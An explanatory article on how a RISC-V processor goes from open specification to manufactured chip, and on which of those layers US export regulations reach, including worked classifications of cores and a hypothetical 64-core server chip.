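# Which layers of the RISC-V ecosystem export controls can reach

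## What lies between the RISC-V specification and a working chip

RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is an instruction set architecture (ISA), which specifies the instructions a processor can execute. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began work on it in 2010, and RISC-V International, a non-profit based in Switzerland since 2020, now maintains it. Anyone may read the specification and build a processor that follows it without paying a fee. The main alternatives, from Intel and the British firm Arm, are proprietary, and a company normally needs a licence from the owner to design a processor that uses one.

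This openness has drawn RISC-V into export policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, members of a House of Representatives committee on China warned the Secretary of Commerce in November 2023 that RISC-V could undermine those controls by helping China develop its own chip design industry. But turning the specification into a chip takes work by many people, only some of whom publish what they make.

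### One instruction, two circuits

A processor runs a program as a long series of simple commands, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another point in the program. The ISA lists the commands, defines what each one does, and assigns each a pattern of zeros and ones.

ADD is a good example. A program for a RISC-V processor can use 32 registers, which are small storage slots for the numbers in use at the moment. ADD, as RISC-V International's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* defines it, takes the numbers in two registers and writes their sum into a third. If the sum is too long for the register, the processor keeps the low-order bits and ignores the rest. RISC-V International's instruction listing gives the pattern: seven zeros, five bits for the second source register, five for the first, three more zeros, five bits for the destination,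 and finally 0110011. The command to add registers 6 and 7 and put the result in register 5 therefore looks like this:

`0000000 00111 00110 000 00101 0110011`

Change the second bit from the left to a one and the command becomes a subtraction.

The specification leaves open, by design, how the circuit should carry out the sum. RISC-V International's *Introduction* to the manual describes the ISA as "the software-visible interface to a wide variety of implementations". One example is SERV, a free design meant to be the smallest possible RISC-V processor. It handles a number one bit per clock cycle, according to SERV's *Datasheet*, and its arithmetic unit needs 32 cycles for an operation. The whole processor fits into the equivalent of about 2,100 simple logic gates.

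XiangShan, a high-performance open design, is at the other extreme. The Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences started it in 2019 and now develops it with the non-profit Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip. *XiangShan* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the third generation, Kunminghu, which decodes six instructions in each cycle and has four integer arithmetic units. Kunminghu executes instructions out of order, starting each one when its inputs are ready, and uses 224 physical integer registers to keep track of them, though a program can name only 32. The pattern above means ADD on both designs, although SERV works on 32-bit numbers and Kunminghu on 64-bit ones.

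RISC-V International likens the specification to a dictionary, which cannot run programs. The comparison is useful for export policy because the specification defines exactly what a processor must do but includes none of the engineering that separates a high-performance core like Kunminghu from a minimal one like SERV.

### Following a server processor from document to chip

A Chinese company that wants to sell a data-centre processor starts with the RISC-V specifications, which are free documents. RISC-V consists of a small base and many optional extensions, so a program that runs on one RISC-V processor may fail on another that lacks the instructions it uses. To prevent this, a profile lists the extensions that every processor of a certain class must have. RVA23 is the profile for 64-bit processors that run operating systems such as Linux. RISC-V International's *RVA23 Profiles* (2024)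 made two previously optional features mandatory: vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, and support for hypervisors, the software that lets one machine host several virtual ones. A company could ignore the profile, but it would lose access to some software. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has announced that its RISC-V builds now support only RVA23. A further specification covers server hardware and firmware, and its version 1.0 was out by August 2026, according to 钛媒体's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根*, a Chinese industry survey.

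Next the company needs a core, the part of the chip that fetches and executes instructions. Engineers describe a core in register-transfer-level code (RTL), which states what every register and signal does from one clock cycle to the next. Software can then generate the circuit from the RTL. The company can write its own RTL, which is slow. It can download an open core, whose RTL is published under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. XiangShan's, for example, is on GitHub under a permissive Chinese licence called Mulan. Or the company can license a core from a vendor, which supplies confidential RTL or a finished layout under contract, usually for a fee and royalties. Vendors include SiFive, a Silicon Valley company founded by the creators of RISC-V, and Andes, a Taiwanese company that gave up its own proprietary instruction set for RISC-V.

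Why would anyone pay for a core when free ones exist? Mostly for the checking. Vendors verify and guarantee their designs and support the customer afterwards, as Bluespec's *RISC-V Foundation’s New Article Helps Answer the Open Source Processor Question* (2020) points out, whereas Cadence, which sells chip design software, assumes that cores from GitHub vary in quality and certainly in support. Both firms have something to sell here. Still, the history in RISC-V International's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) agrees with them: between 2015 and 2019 the burden of verification was a significant barrier, and companies began to license cores that somebody else had already verified. SiFive itself grew out of a related difficulty. Its founders meant to deliver custom chips, found this far harder than they had expected, and turned to licensing designs instead. (It has since moved back towards hardware.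 Lilly (2026), in *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform*, reported on a SiFive server with 32 of the company's own P870 cores.)

The company then has to adapt either sort of core. Engineers set the size of the caches, choose the number of cores, and may add their own instructions, for which the RISC-V manual sets aside four blocks of codes. A company short of experienced staff can buy this labour as "design services", which range from adapting a core to preparing a layout for the factory. According to Cadence, SiFive and the Czech firm Codasip both sell help with open cores.

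Verification means checking, before manufacture, that the design does what its specification requires, because a wiring error can't be patched once the chip is made. Wang and colleagues describe how the XiangShan team does this. Their DiffTest tool runs the RTL in simulation beside a reference model of the ISA and compares the results. The comparison is difficult because the specification sometimes permits more than one correct behaviour. For instance, a timer may interrupt the program at different moments, and several cores may see each other's writes to memory in different orders. A mismatch is therefore not always a bug, and DiffTest applies rules to identify the legal ones. A second tool takes periodic snapshots of the simulation so that engineers can replay the stretch before an error. The team publishes these tools along with the core. Commercial suppliers sell simulators, ready-made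 tests, and emulators, which are racks of special hardware that run a design much faster than a simulation can.

A core alone is of little use in a data centre. The company must add memory controllers, storage and network connections, and an on-chip network that joins the cores. RISC-V International warns newcomers that they will need to get such designs from elsewhere, possibly for a fee. In 2024 XiangShan's own on-chip network for large numbers of cores was unfinished, and the team offered compatibility with other suppliers' networks in the meantime.

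The company now has RTL for an entire chip and needs a layout, the geometric plan of every transistor and wire. Electronic design automation (EDA) tools do most of this work. They translate RTL into logic gates, place the gates, route the wires between them, and check the result against the factory's rules. The factory supplies these rules and the libraries of standard gates, normally in confidence. Someone who downloads the RTL still needs skilled people to guide the tools through many rounds before the chip is fast and small enough. Even XiangShan drew on another institution for this work, and its documentation credits most of the physical design to engineers at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a Chinese state research laboratory.

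Chip designers send the finished layout to a factory, or foundry, in a step called tape-out. The foundry prints the layout onto silicon wafers, and packaging and testing firms turn the wafers into usable chips. XiangShan's first generation went to tape-out in July 2021, on an older 28-nanometre process, and the chips came back the following January, so a mistake found at this point sets the project back about half a year and wastes the money spent on manufacturing. Foundry capacity may be the tightest limit of all. *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局* (贾丽, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the RISC-V summit in Shenzhen for the newspaper Securities Daily, called it the most urgent constraint on the industry. It reported that some exhibitors had orders for 60,000 units but had delivered only 20,000 to 30,000, because foundries favour their largest customers.

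Software is the last step, although work on it starts much earlier. A toolchain is the set of programs (compiler, assembler, linker, debugger and libraries) that turns a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. The basic RISC-V tools are public, and Wang and colleagues used the free compiler GCC for their own performance tests. Adapting the software and tuning the system for a new high-end processor can still take more than a year on their own, according to Rong Zhicheng, a co-founder of the Shenzhen processor company RiVAI, cited by 贾丽. Custom instructions add to this work, because a standard compiler will not use them until someone adds support for them.

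In October 2026, the Hangzhou company SpacemiT and the XiangShan team launched the V100, a real chip much like the imaginary one. The server processor took about three years to develop. ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026) reports that six of the V100's 46 cores are XiangShan Kunminghu cores and the other forty are SpacemiT's own X100 cores. A company can therefore combine open and private cores on the same chip.

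### The layers, public and private

*GenAI-Driven Approach to RISC-V Supply Chain Exploration* (Petrovic, Schamschurko and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this scattered network of core designers, EDA suppliers, foundries and packaging firms with older, vertically integrated chip businesses. The table sorts what these and other suppliers provide by whether the public can obtain it.

| Layer | Public | Held by a firm |
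|---|---|---|
| Instruction set and profile | The RISC-V manual; RVA23; the server specifications | A vendor's own custom instructions |
| Core | RTL of open cores such as XiangShan and SERV | Licensed cores from SiFive, Andes and others; cores that a chip maker keeps to itself |
| Adaptation | Documentation and configurable code | Engineers' time, in-house or bought as design services |
| Verification | Reference simulators, architecture test suites, DiffTest | Commercial simulators, emulators and test packages; a vendor's own verification work |
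| Rest of the chip | Some caches and interconnects | Many memory controllers, high-speed connections and on-chip networks |
| Layout | Some open EDA tools | Commercial EDA tools; the foundry's rules and gate libraries; layout services |
| Manufacturing | Nothing | Foundry capacity, packaging and testing |
| Software | Compilers, Linux, common libraries | Tuning for one chip; private libraries |

The public column has the most entries at the top and in the last row, and fewer towards manufacturing, where what is supplied is no longer information. The table does not compare quality. Sharing a row does not mean that an open EDA tool is as good as a commercial one, and the same applies to cores.

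### Export licences, reach and leverage

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. It is separate from the licences mentioned so far, by which the owner of a design lets others use it. SiFive may be willing to license a core to a customer and still need the government's permission to deliver it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most commercial goods, software and technology. The item can be a shipment of chips, a file or an engineer's know-how, though technology and software that count as published generally fall outside the regulations.

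From here on, "reach" means legal authority over a transfer. "Leverage" means the power to change what the recipient can do by withholding the item, given the substitutes available. If BIS can stop an American firm from delivering a core, but the Chinese customer can download one that serves it nearly as well, BIS has reach and very little leverage. For a scarce item made abroad without American inputs, BIS could lack reach even though withholding the item would limit what the recipient can do.

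Export controls on the specification look weak in both legal reach and likely effect. CSET argues that BIS cannot stop a foreign body from publishing a standard or Chinese companies from helping to write it. The one clear option CSET sees is to restrict American participation, and it doubts that this would slow Chinese designers much. Because the specification is the most public layer, this argument does not automatically apply to the licensed cores, the EDA tools or the foundries. Each of those needs a separate assessment of whether the law reaches it and whether withholding it would matter.

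## Legal text: which layers are subject to US export law

Under US law, BIS uses the phrase "subject to the EAR" for everything within its jurisdiction. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out that jurisdiction, separates it from the question of whether an item needs a licence (the points below follow the text of 17 August 2026). These regulations do not limit who may receive an item that is outside the EAR. An item that is subject to the EAR needs a licence only where another rule requires one for that item, destination, use or customer. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on BIS's control list get the label EAR99, and many of them are exported without a licence.

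An exporter has to determine whether an item is subject to the EAR before classifying it. Classification gives the item its ECCN, the code that determines which licence rules apply. BIS warns that its classification rulings do not establish that an item is subject to the EAR.

### Is RTL technology or software?

The EAR sort items into commodities, software and technology. A finished chip is a commodity. BIS defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as repair. It can take any form, including blueprints, engineering designs and "computer-aided design files". Development covers every stage before serial production, and BIS's examples include design data and layouts. Software is a collection of programs in a tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that someone can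 convert into executable form.

A chip layout fits the definition of technology almost word for word. RTL is harder to classify. CERN's *What is special about gateware?* describes code in hardware description languages as having a "dual nature", because it behaves as software in a simulator and as design files when an engineer bases a chip on it. XiangShan's RTL runs in simulation, so it is hard to deny that such code can be converted into executable form.

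When a customer receives RTL to make a chip, it is still better read as "technology" than as "software", because the customer is obtaining information for developing a circuit and being able to simulate it is incidental. BIS also marks its definition of "program" for four categories of the control list, and electronics, the category for chips, is not among them. This supports the "technology" reading only slightly, since the definition of "software" applies to all categories.

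BIS's guidance supports the same conclusion, though it doesn't mention RTL. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), BIS considers a phone whose makers used American software only at the engineering stage. It concludes that in most cases the software directly produces "the product design". Earlier guidance, *General Prohibition No. 3*, refers to a semiconductor design as a foreign-produced item. BIS thus treats a design as an item distinct from both the tool and the chip, but neither document classifies it as technology or software. A company that needs certainty has to ask BIS for a ruling.

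Whether an item counts as technology or software often makes no difference, because publication can remove either from US export control and the rules on sharing knowledge cover both technology and source code. The distinction does affect how encryption is treated and how American content in foreign cores is calculated.

### What publication removes

Technology or software is "published", and so outside the EAR, when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion overrides the usual grounds for jurisdiction, including American origin, and it covers the RISC-V manual.

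BIS's export rules also exclude technology that engineers release while drafting a standard, provided that they intend to publish the standard and that the technology is EAR99 or on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons. Some cryptographic and spacecraft items also qualify. The exclusion would not let an American engineer share more tightly controlled design know-how through a working group.

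Whether code counts as published depends on whether recipients may pass it on, not on its price. A subscription that any individual can buy counts as publication. According to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, any open-source project whose code is openly available on the internet should meet this test. A licensed core does not meet it, however many customers have it, because its RTL is confidential. A website that requires users to log in is probably still public, because BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) accepts that a library can be open even if it controls entry for security reasons. That reasoning would not cover a website that chooses its users.

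Published encryption software has a separate rule and remains subject to the EAR unless it meets the conditions of section 742.15(b), which are easy to meet. The section excludes publicly available encryption source code from the EAR even if companies must pay a royalty to sell products based on it. The publisher must notify BIS only if the code performs "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods. Before March 2021 the duty to notify was wider, as Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021) explains.

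Whether RTL counts as software or technology could matter for an open core with encryption circuits. If RTL is software, the core relies on section 742.15(b) to fall outside US export law. If it is technology, ordinary publication is enough, because the encryption exception covers only software. A published core that uses standard ciphers falls outside the law either way.

BIS could conceivably change the rule to cover public RTL. It already controls one kind of freely posted file, those ready for a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame, though it has written no such exception for chip designs. BIS also says Part 734 describes how far it has exercised its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. But it would probably have to defend a new rule in court, and it would need some way to enforce the rule against copies already in China.

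### How a foreign-made core comes under the EAR

Unless an exclusion applies, everything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, including a foreign company's confidential RTL on a server in California. Items abroad can become subject to the EAR in three main ways.

A core can be subject to the EAR because it is of US origin, and it then remains subject wherever it goes. A customer in Singapore who forwards SiFive's RTL to Shanghai is therefore making a "reexport" under US rules. Part 734 has no test for the origin of a design written jointly by teams in several countries, a problem Arm faced with its cores when the United States restricted Huawei.

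Another is American content. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if its controlled American content exceeds a *de minimis* share, which is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed countries. The calculation is:

share = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made item) × 100

Suppose a Taiwanese firm sells a core for $2 million, and the core contains a vector unit for which the firm paid an American supplier a single fee of $600,000. BIS counts the vector unit only if sending it to China on its own would require a licence. If so, the US share of the core's price is 30%, which is over the limit; otherwise it is zero. BIS also leaves the part 744 rules on particular customers and uses out of this calculation, so the unit does not count merely because the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that face special licence requirements.

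If the core is software, the firm may value it by adding its actual sales to an estimate of future ones. Ten sales would bring the total to $20 million and the American share down to 3%. If the core is technology, the firm cannot count sales this way, and it must send BIS a report and wait thirty days before relying on the exemption. Some items have no threshold. For example, foreign encryption technology is subject to the EAR if it incorporates any amount of American encryption technology under ECCN 5E002.

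The calculation of American content changes again once a foundry has made the chip, because BIS does not regard technology or source code used to design a product as incorporated in it. SiFive cores would therefore add no American content to a foreign-made chip, even one built entirely around them.

The remaining route, the foreign direct product rule, can apply to an item with no American content because it depends on how the item was made. BIS defines a direct product as the "immediate product" of technology or software. A foreign item may qualify if specified technology or software produced it directly. It may also qualify if it came from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of specified American technology or software, a test that matters most for foundries.

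Section 734.9 contains eleven foreign direct product rules, each combining conditions about the item with conditions about its destination, use or recipient. The national security rule, for example, applies to a foreign core bound for China only if the core is under national security controls and is the direct product of American technology or software sensitive enough to require a written assurance from the recipient. The rules for certain companies on the Entity List cover a much wider range of products. BIS (2024) added rules aimed at the production of advanced chips.

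The term "direct product" is hard to apply to chip design. In its answer about the phone, BIS equates the direct product with whatever the American software produces. That fits a layout tool, which generates the layout. It fits RTL less well if an engineer typed the code and used an American simulator only to check it, because the simulator arguably produced test results rather than the design. But BIS's remark that engineering software usually produces "the product design" is broad enough to cover RTL, and BIS has not said whether RTL written this way counts.

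BIS treats chips designed in the United States and manufactured abroad as direct products of the American technology used to design them, if that technology has one of the listed ECCNs. The EAR may therefore cover a foreign design made with an American tool, or a foreign-made chip based on an American design, but each needs its own analysis.

Using published American code does not trigger this rule, because that code is not subject to the EAR. A published foreign design is also not subject to the EAR, even if its designers used American tools. A chip made from that design can still be subject to the EAR, because the exclusion for published material covers information and software, not hardware.

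### Why a conversation can be an export

Technology is information, so a person can transfer it without sending a file. BIS uses the word "release" for spoken or written exchanges of technology or source code, and for letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals them. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Californian core vendor shows its confidential RTL to a visiting Chinese engineer, that is a deemed export to China. Explaining the same design by telephone to someone in Shanghai is an ordinary export.

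Technology can be subject to US jurisdiction without requiring a licence. In *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), BIS explained that the new regional stability controls on advanced chips did not apply to deemed exports, but that the anti-terrorism controls did, for nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria. Foreign engineers who had lawfully received technology before the change needed new permission only for different technology, even if it fell under the same ECCN.

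Providing access to software can also be an export. BIS classifies a licence key the same way as the software it unlocks. If a chip designer is added to the Entity List after buying an EDA tool, the supplier may need a licence to send a renewal key, even though the original sale required none. US export controls can therefore still reach tools already in China, at least when those tools depend on renewable keys.

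### Five items under the rules

The RISC-V specification is a published PDF, so it is not subject to the EAR, whether or not it counts as "technology". It is less clear whether conversations about the specification are subject to the EAR. An American engineer who privately explains how her employer's core executes an instruction quickly has gone beyond the specification and may be exporting unpublished technology.

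XiangShan's public repository is also not subject to US export law. This holds even though GitHub is an American company, and whether or not the developers used American design tools. The only arguable point is that someone may have to notify BIS if the RTL counts as software and includes non-standard encryption. The exclusion covers only what the team has posted, so an unpublished layout of the same core would need separate analysis, as would the finished chip.

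SiFive's confidential RTL is subject to the EAR when sent from California under contract, because it is leaving the United States and SiFive has not published it. A module written by a foreign office would also be subject if sent from California. If the foreign office sent the module straight to China, its status would be harder to determine because its origin might be disputed. Whether SiFive needs a licence to send any of this depends on the ECCN, the customer and the use.

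Implementing RISC-V or competing with an American product does not by itself make Andes RTL sent from Taiwan subject to the EAR. If Andes wrote the core in Taiwan without controlled American code, neither its origin nor its content brings it under the EAR, which leaves the direct product rule. A general-purpose core sent to an ordinary Chinese customer is probably outside the EAR. This is less certain if the customer is on the Entity List with one of the relevant footnotes, because the EAR's reach could then depend on the dispute over whether an American tool "produced" the RTL. A separate rule for technology behind the most advanced AI chips applies worldwide, whoever the customer is. Taiwan's own export law applies independently of the EAR.

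A private modification of XiangShan, made with help from an American engineer, is the most difficult of the five. The original code is not subject to the EAR, but BIS treats a modified design as a new item with its own technology, so the publication of XiangShan does not cover unpublished changes. Even unpublished changes would be foreign technology if a Chinese company made them in Beijing without American help, and only the usual routes could bring them under American law.

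The engineer's help is easier to assess than the resulting core. If she works in the United States and sends unpublished design advice to Beijing, she is exporting technology, unless she only explains what is already in the public repository. An academic collaboration might also fall outside the controls, because BIS excludes technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, but paid work on a confidential product would not qualify. If she lives in Beijing and devises the changes there, whether they are of US origin is debatable, and separate rules on the activities of US persons may matter more.

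Whether the whole modified core becomes subject to the EAR depends on what she contributed. If she wrote one block, the company would have to compare the block's value with the core's, and the block would count only if it needed a licence for the destination. The core's value would be guesswork because it started as free code and has never been on sale, although BIS allows comparable prices or production costs as a basis. If her contribution was specified technology and the core is its immediate product, the direct product rule might apply instead.

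Even then, the practical effect could be small. A company that keeps the core for its own use inside China makes no further export, and a transfer within the country occurs only if the end use or end user changes. Export controls become relevant again when the company sends the design to a foreign foundry or supplies it to another Chinese firm. If the company publishes the modified RTL, the code is no longer subject to the EAR, except where the encryption rule applies, but competitors can then use it too.

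## Legal text: how unpublished cores and tools are classified

Whether SiFive needs a licence to send its confidential RTL to Shanghai depends first on the core's ECCN.

BIS lists the ECCNs in its Commerce Control List, and the current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. In a code such as 3E002, the first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A for hardware, D for software, E for technology). Each entry also lists BIS's reasons for control, which an exporter looks up in a chart of countries. For China, national security (NS) and regional stability (RS) controls usually trigger a licence requirement. Anti-terrorism (AT) controls do not, so an item that BIS controls only for that reason can normally go to a Chinese company without a licence.

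The table lists the main entries that could cover an unpublished core or a design tool. The last column assumes a civilian buyer in China that faces no restrictions of its own.

| ECCN | What it covers | Threshold | Reasons | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3E001 | Technology for developing or producing listed chips and equipment, including AI chips | The limits for the chip or equipment itself | Mainly NS, RS, AT | Yes |
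| 3E002 | Technology for processor cores | 32-bit arithmetic plus one of three vector or number-handling features | NS, AT | Yes |
| 3E991 | Technology for ordinary processors | For example, a clock above 25 MHz, or 5 GFLOPS with 32-bit arithmetic | AT | No |
| 4E001 | Technology for powerful computers | Over 24 weighted teraflops | Mainly NS, RS, AT | Yes |
| 3D001 | Software specially designed for developing or producing listed chips and equipment | The limits for the chip or equipment itself | NS, RS, AT | Yes |
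| 3D006 | Design software for chips with gate-all-around transistors | Turns RTL into a layout, or optimises power or timing | NS, AT | Yes |
| 3D991 | Software specially designed for ordinary processors | As for 3E991 | AT | No |
| EAR99 | Anything subject to the EAR that no entry covers | None | None | No |

The important boundary for a core vendor is between 3E002 and 3E991. A core classified under 3E002 needs a licence for every Chinese customer, while one under 3E991 needs a licence only for certain customers and uses.

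### The entry for processor cores

3E002 covers technology for developing or producing a processor core whose arithmetic unit is at least 32 bits wide, if the core also has any of these features:

- a vector unit that performs more than two floating-point vector calculations at once and has registers of at least 32 elements each
- more than four floating-point results per clock cycle, on numbers of 64 bits or longer
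- more than eight 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulate results per cycle

Floating-point is the usual format for scientific calculation because it can represent very large numbers and small fractions. Fixed-point numbers keep a set number of digits after the point and are common in signal processing. BIS excludes integer-only formats from the fixed-point test.

The floating-point test is the most likely to catch a server core. A 256-bit vector unit works on four 64-bit numbers at a time, so a core with one such unit produces four results per cycle and stays within the limit. Adding a second unit raises the total to eight, which exceeds it.

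Narrower cores are harder to classify. Many vector units multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which performs two operations but delivers one result. 3E002 refers to "operation results" and has no rule for counting this step. A core with two 128-bit units could therefore be counted as producing four results per cycle, which is allowed, or eight, which is not. The vendor of such a core has good reason to ask BIS for a ruling.

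BIS makes two exceptions, and neither is much use to the vendor of a modern server core. One is for "multimedia extensions", which the entry does not define. A vendor's claim that its vector instructions qualify looks weak, because the RISC-V vector extension handles 64-bit scientific arithmetic as well as video and sound. The other exception is for cores that use manufacturing technology of 130 nanometres or larger and have five or fewer metal layers. RTL is not tied to one manufacturing process, so a vendor could hardly rely on this exception if its customer were free to use the same code on a 7-nanometre process.

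A vendor might also deliver a version of the core with only one vector unit. That should work if the second unit is absent from the code. If the customer can restore the second unit by changing a setting, the vendor has still delivered the design of the wider core.

Whether RTL is technology or software matters most in practice here, because BIS has no software entry equivalent to 3E002. If RTL were software, a core for an ordinary server chip would fall outside 3D001, which covers software for certain listed chips and chip-making equipment. It would come under 3D991 instead, and a civilian company in China could receive it without a licence. The better reading is still that RTL supplied for making a chip is technology. Even if a vendor successfully argued that its RTL was software, it would have to withhold its detailed design documents, which are technology on any reading.

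This control follows the Wassenaar list, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* includes 3E002 among the entries that BIS revised to match that list. Vendors in Britain, Japan and most of the European Union therefore face a similar limit under their own laws. Arm's *Neoverse V1* has two 256-bit vector units, which puts it over the floating-point limit. This is consistent with Silicon UK's *ARM Refuses To Sell Advanced Chip Designs To Alibaba*, which attributes Arm's refusal to license its Neoverse V designs to their high performance and the Wassenaar controls.

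### How BIS measures computers and AI chips

3E002 concerns a single core. For whole computers and chips, BIS uses two other measures.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) applies to computers. It adds up the peak speeds of the processors and gives each a weight:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the number of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications that a processor can perform per second, in trillions. For R, BIS does have a rule for the combined step, and counts the addition and the multiplication separately. W is 0.9 for a "vector processor" and 0.3 for any other. The total is measured in weighted teraflops (WT).

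The weights date from a 2006 change in the formula. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the previous formula treated machines built from cheap, widely available microprocessors much like special-order vector supercomputers, which US agencies considered more important to national security. The definition of a vector processor still reflects those supercomputers. It requires at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers, each holding 64 64-bit numbers (4,096 bits). Most server processors have far shorter registers and get the lower weight.

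ECCN 4A003 covers computers above 70 WT, for national security reasons. The limit for technology is lower, with 4E001 covering know-how for developing or producing computers above 24 WT. Computers from 0.0128 WT up to the 4A003 limit fall under 4A994, which BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Technology for these computers falls under the matching entry, 4E992, unless 4E001 applies.

BIS counts processors together if they share memory, but not if they communicate over a network. A data centre full of servers is therefore not one computer for this purpose. (BIS has a separate end-use rule for supercomputers.)

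Total Processing Performance (TPP) applies to chips, and BIS uses it in 3A090, the entry for AI chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The designer adds up the figures for all processing units on the chip and, if the chip handles several number formats, uses the highest total.

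A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090 whatever its size. Below that, 3A090 covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, and BIS also considers their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. (Only logic made with non-planar transistors, the kind used in advanced processes, counts towards the area.) These chips fall under 3A090 if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, or a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6.

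The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the October 2022 chip controls as intended to focus on "key, cutting-edge technologies". General-purpose processors can in principle exceed the limits, but they are far below them.

### A 64-core server processor

Suppose a Chinese company licenses a RISC-V core from an American vendor and puts 64 copies on a server chip. Shilov's *Chinese Company Develops 64-Core RISC-V CPU With American Company's Core Design* describes a similar real project. In this hypothetical chip, each core runs at 3 GHz and has two 256-bit vector units, each of which can start a multiply-add on all its numbers every cycle.

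Each unit handles four 64-bit numbers, so a core performs eight multiply-adds per cycle, or 16 operations. The speed follows:

- one core: 16 × 3 billion = 48 billion operations per second, or 48 GFLOPS
- 64 cores: 64 × 48 = 3,072 GFLOPS, or about 3.1 TFLOPS

If the vector registers are also 256 bits long, they hold four 64-bit numbers each, far short of the 64 in the definition of a vector processor. RISC-V lets a program use up to eight registers as one group, but even that gives only 32. The lower weight therefore applies:

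APP = 0.3 × 3.072 = 0.92 WT

At the higher weight the result would be 2.76 WT, which is also far below both limits.

The 64 cores perform 1.536 trillion multiply-adds per second on 64-bit numbers:

TPP = 2 × 1.536 × 64 = 197

Shorter numbers do not change the result if the units keep the same width. With 8-bit numbers, for example, the chip performs eight times as many operations, but each counts for an eighth as much.

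| Test | Example | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer (4A003) | 0.92 WT | Over 70 WT | Below |
| Computer technology (4E001) | 0.92 WT | Over 24 WT | Below |
| AI chip (3A090) | TPP of 197 | 4,800, or 1,600 at high density | Below |
| Ordinary processor (3A991) | 48 GFLOPS per core | 5 GFLOPS | Above |
| Core technology (3E002) | At least 8 results per cycle | Over 4 results | Above |

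The finished chip therefore falls under 3A991, the entry for ordinary processors, and a civilian company in China could buy it without a licence. A server built around the chip falls under 4A994, with the same result. But the confidential RTL for one of the chip's 64 cores falls under 3E002 and needs a licence. BIS has a licence exception for some technology it controls on national security grounds, and 3E002 is eligible, but the exception does not extend to China.

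The core exceeds the limit in 3E002 only on its floating-point results. Its 256-bit registers each hold eight 32-bit numbers, and the test for vector units requires 32 of them. A RISC-V program could reach 32 by grouping registers, but the wording of 3E002 leaves open whether a group counts as a register. The answer doesn't matter for this core, which already exceeds the floating-point limit, but it could for a core with long registers and slower arithmetic.

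None of this changes if the company builds a larger server. The server would need 27 of these chips sharing memory to exceed the 24 WT limit in 4E001, and 76 to exceed the 70 WT limit in 4A003.

Arm's products now show the same difference between a chip and its core. According to Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China*, Arm plans to sell Chinese customers a finished server processor with 136 Neoverse V3 cores, although it cannot license the V3 core to Chinese chip designers. Arm has not disclosed the chip's floating-point speed. If each core did as much work per cycle as the core in the example, the chip would reach about 8 TFLOPS at 3.7 GHz, which is 2.4 WT and a TPP of about 515. Arm also has a reference design for a rack with 60 of these chips, or 8,160 cores. Their combined performance would be about 145 WT, but BIS would not count it as a total if only a network connected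 the chips.

One reason to restrict a core more tightly than the chip that contains it is that a company with the core's RTL can keep making chips from it, and can study and change the design. A company that buys only the chips has to come back for more, and the seller can stop supplying them. Tom's Hardware gives a similar reason, that licensing the core would transfer semiconductor know-how.

CSET noted that US chip controls do not cover processor architectures "except in narrow circumstances", and expected general-purpose processors to reach the AI-chip thresholds eventually. The chip in the example would have to be more than 24 times as fast to reach a TPP of 4,800, which would take 1,563 of the same cores at the same speed. It would reach that threshold much sooner with added matrix units, which perform many multiply-adds at once for AI work.

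3E001 would become relevant if a chip exceeded the thresholds, but it covers only technology "required" for a listed item. The EAR define "required" technology as the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. A RISC-V core that only starts up an AI chip and schedules its work probably does not qualify, while one that contains the chip's matrix units probably does. 3E001 also applies to AI-chip technology leaving China, which may affect a Chinese designer who sends a layout to a foreign foundry.

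### Ordinary cores and the 5 GFLOPS note

Most licensed cores that 3E002 does not cover fall under 3E991, which covers technology for the chips in 3A991. Those chips include any microprocessor or microcontroller with a clock above 25 MHz, so even a modest microcontroller core is likely to qualify. EAR99 covers little more than the slowest and simplest designs.

The difference between 3E991 and EAR99 hardly matters for a civilian sale to China, but it can matter a great deal for a military one because a note in 3E991 refers exporters to section 744.17 of the EAR. The note applies to microprocessors that reach 5 GFLOPS and have an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide, and to the software and technology for developing or producing them.

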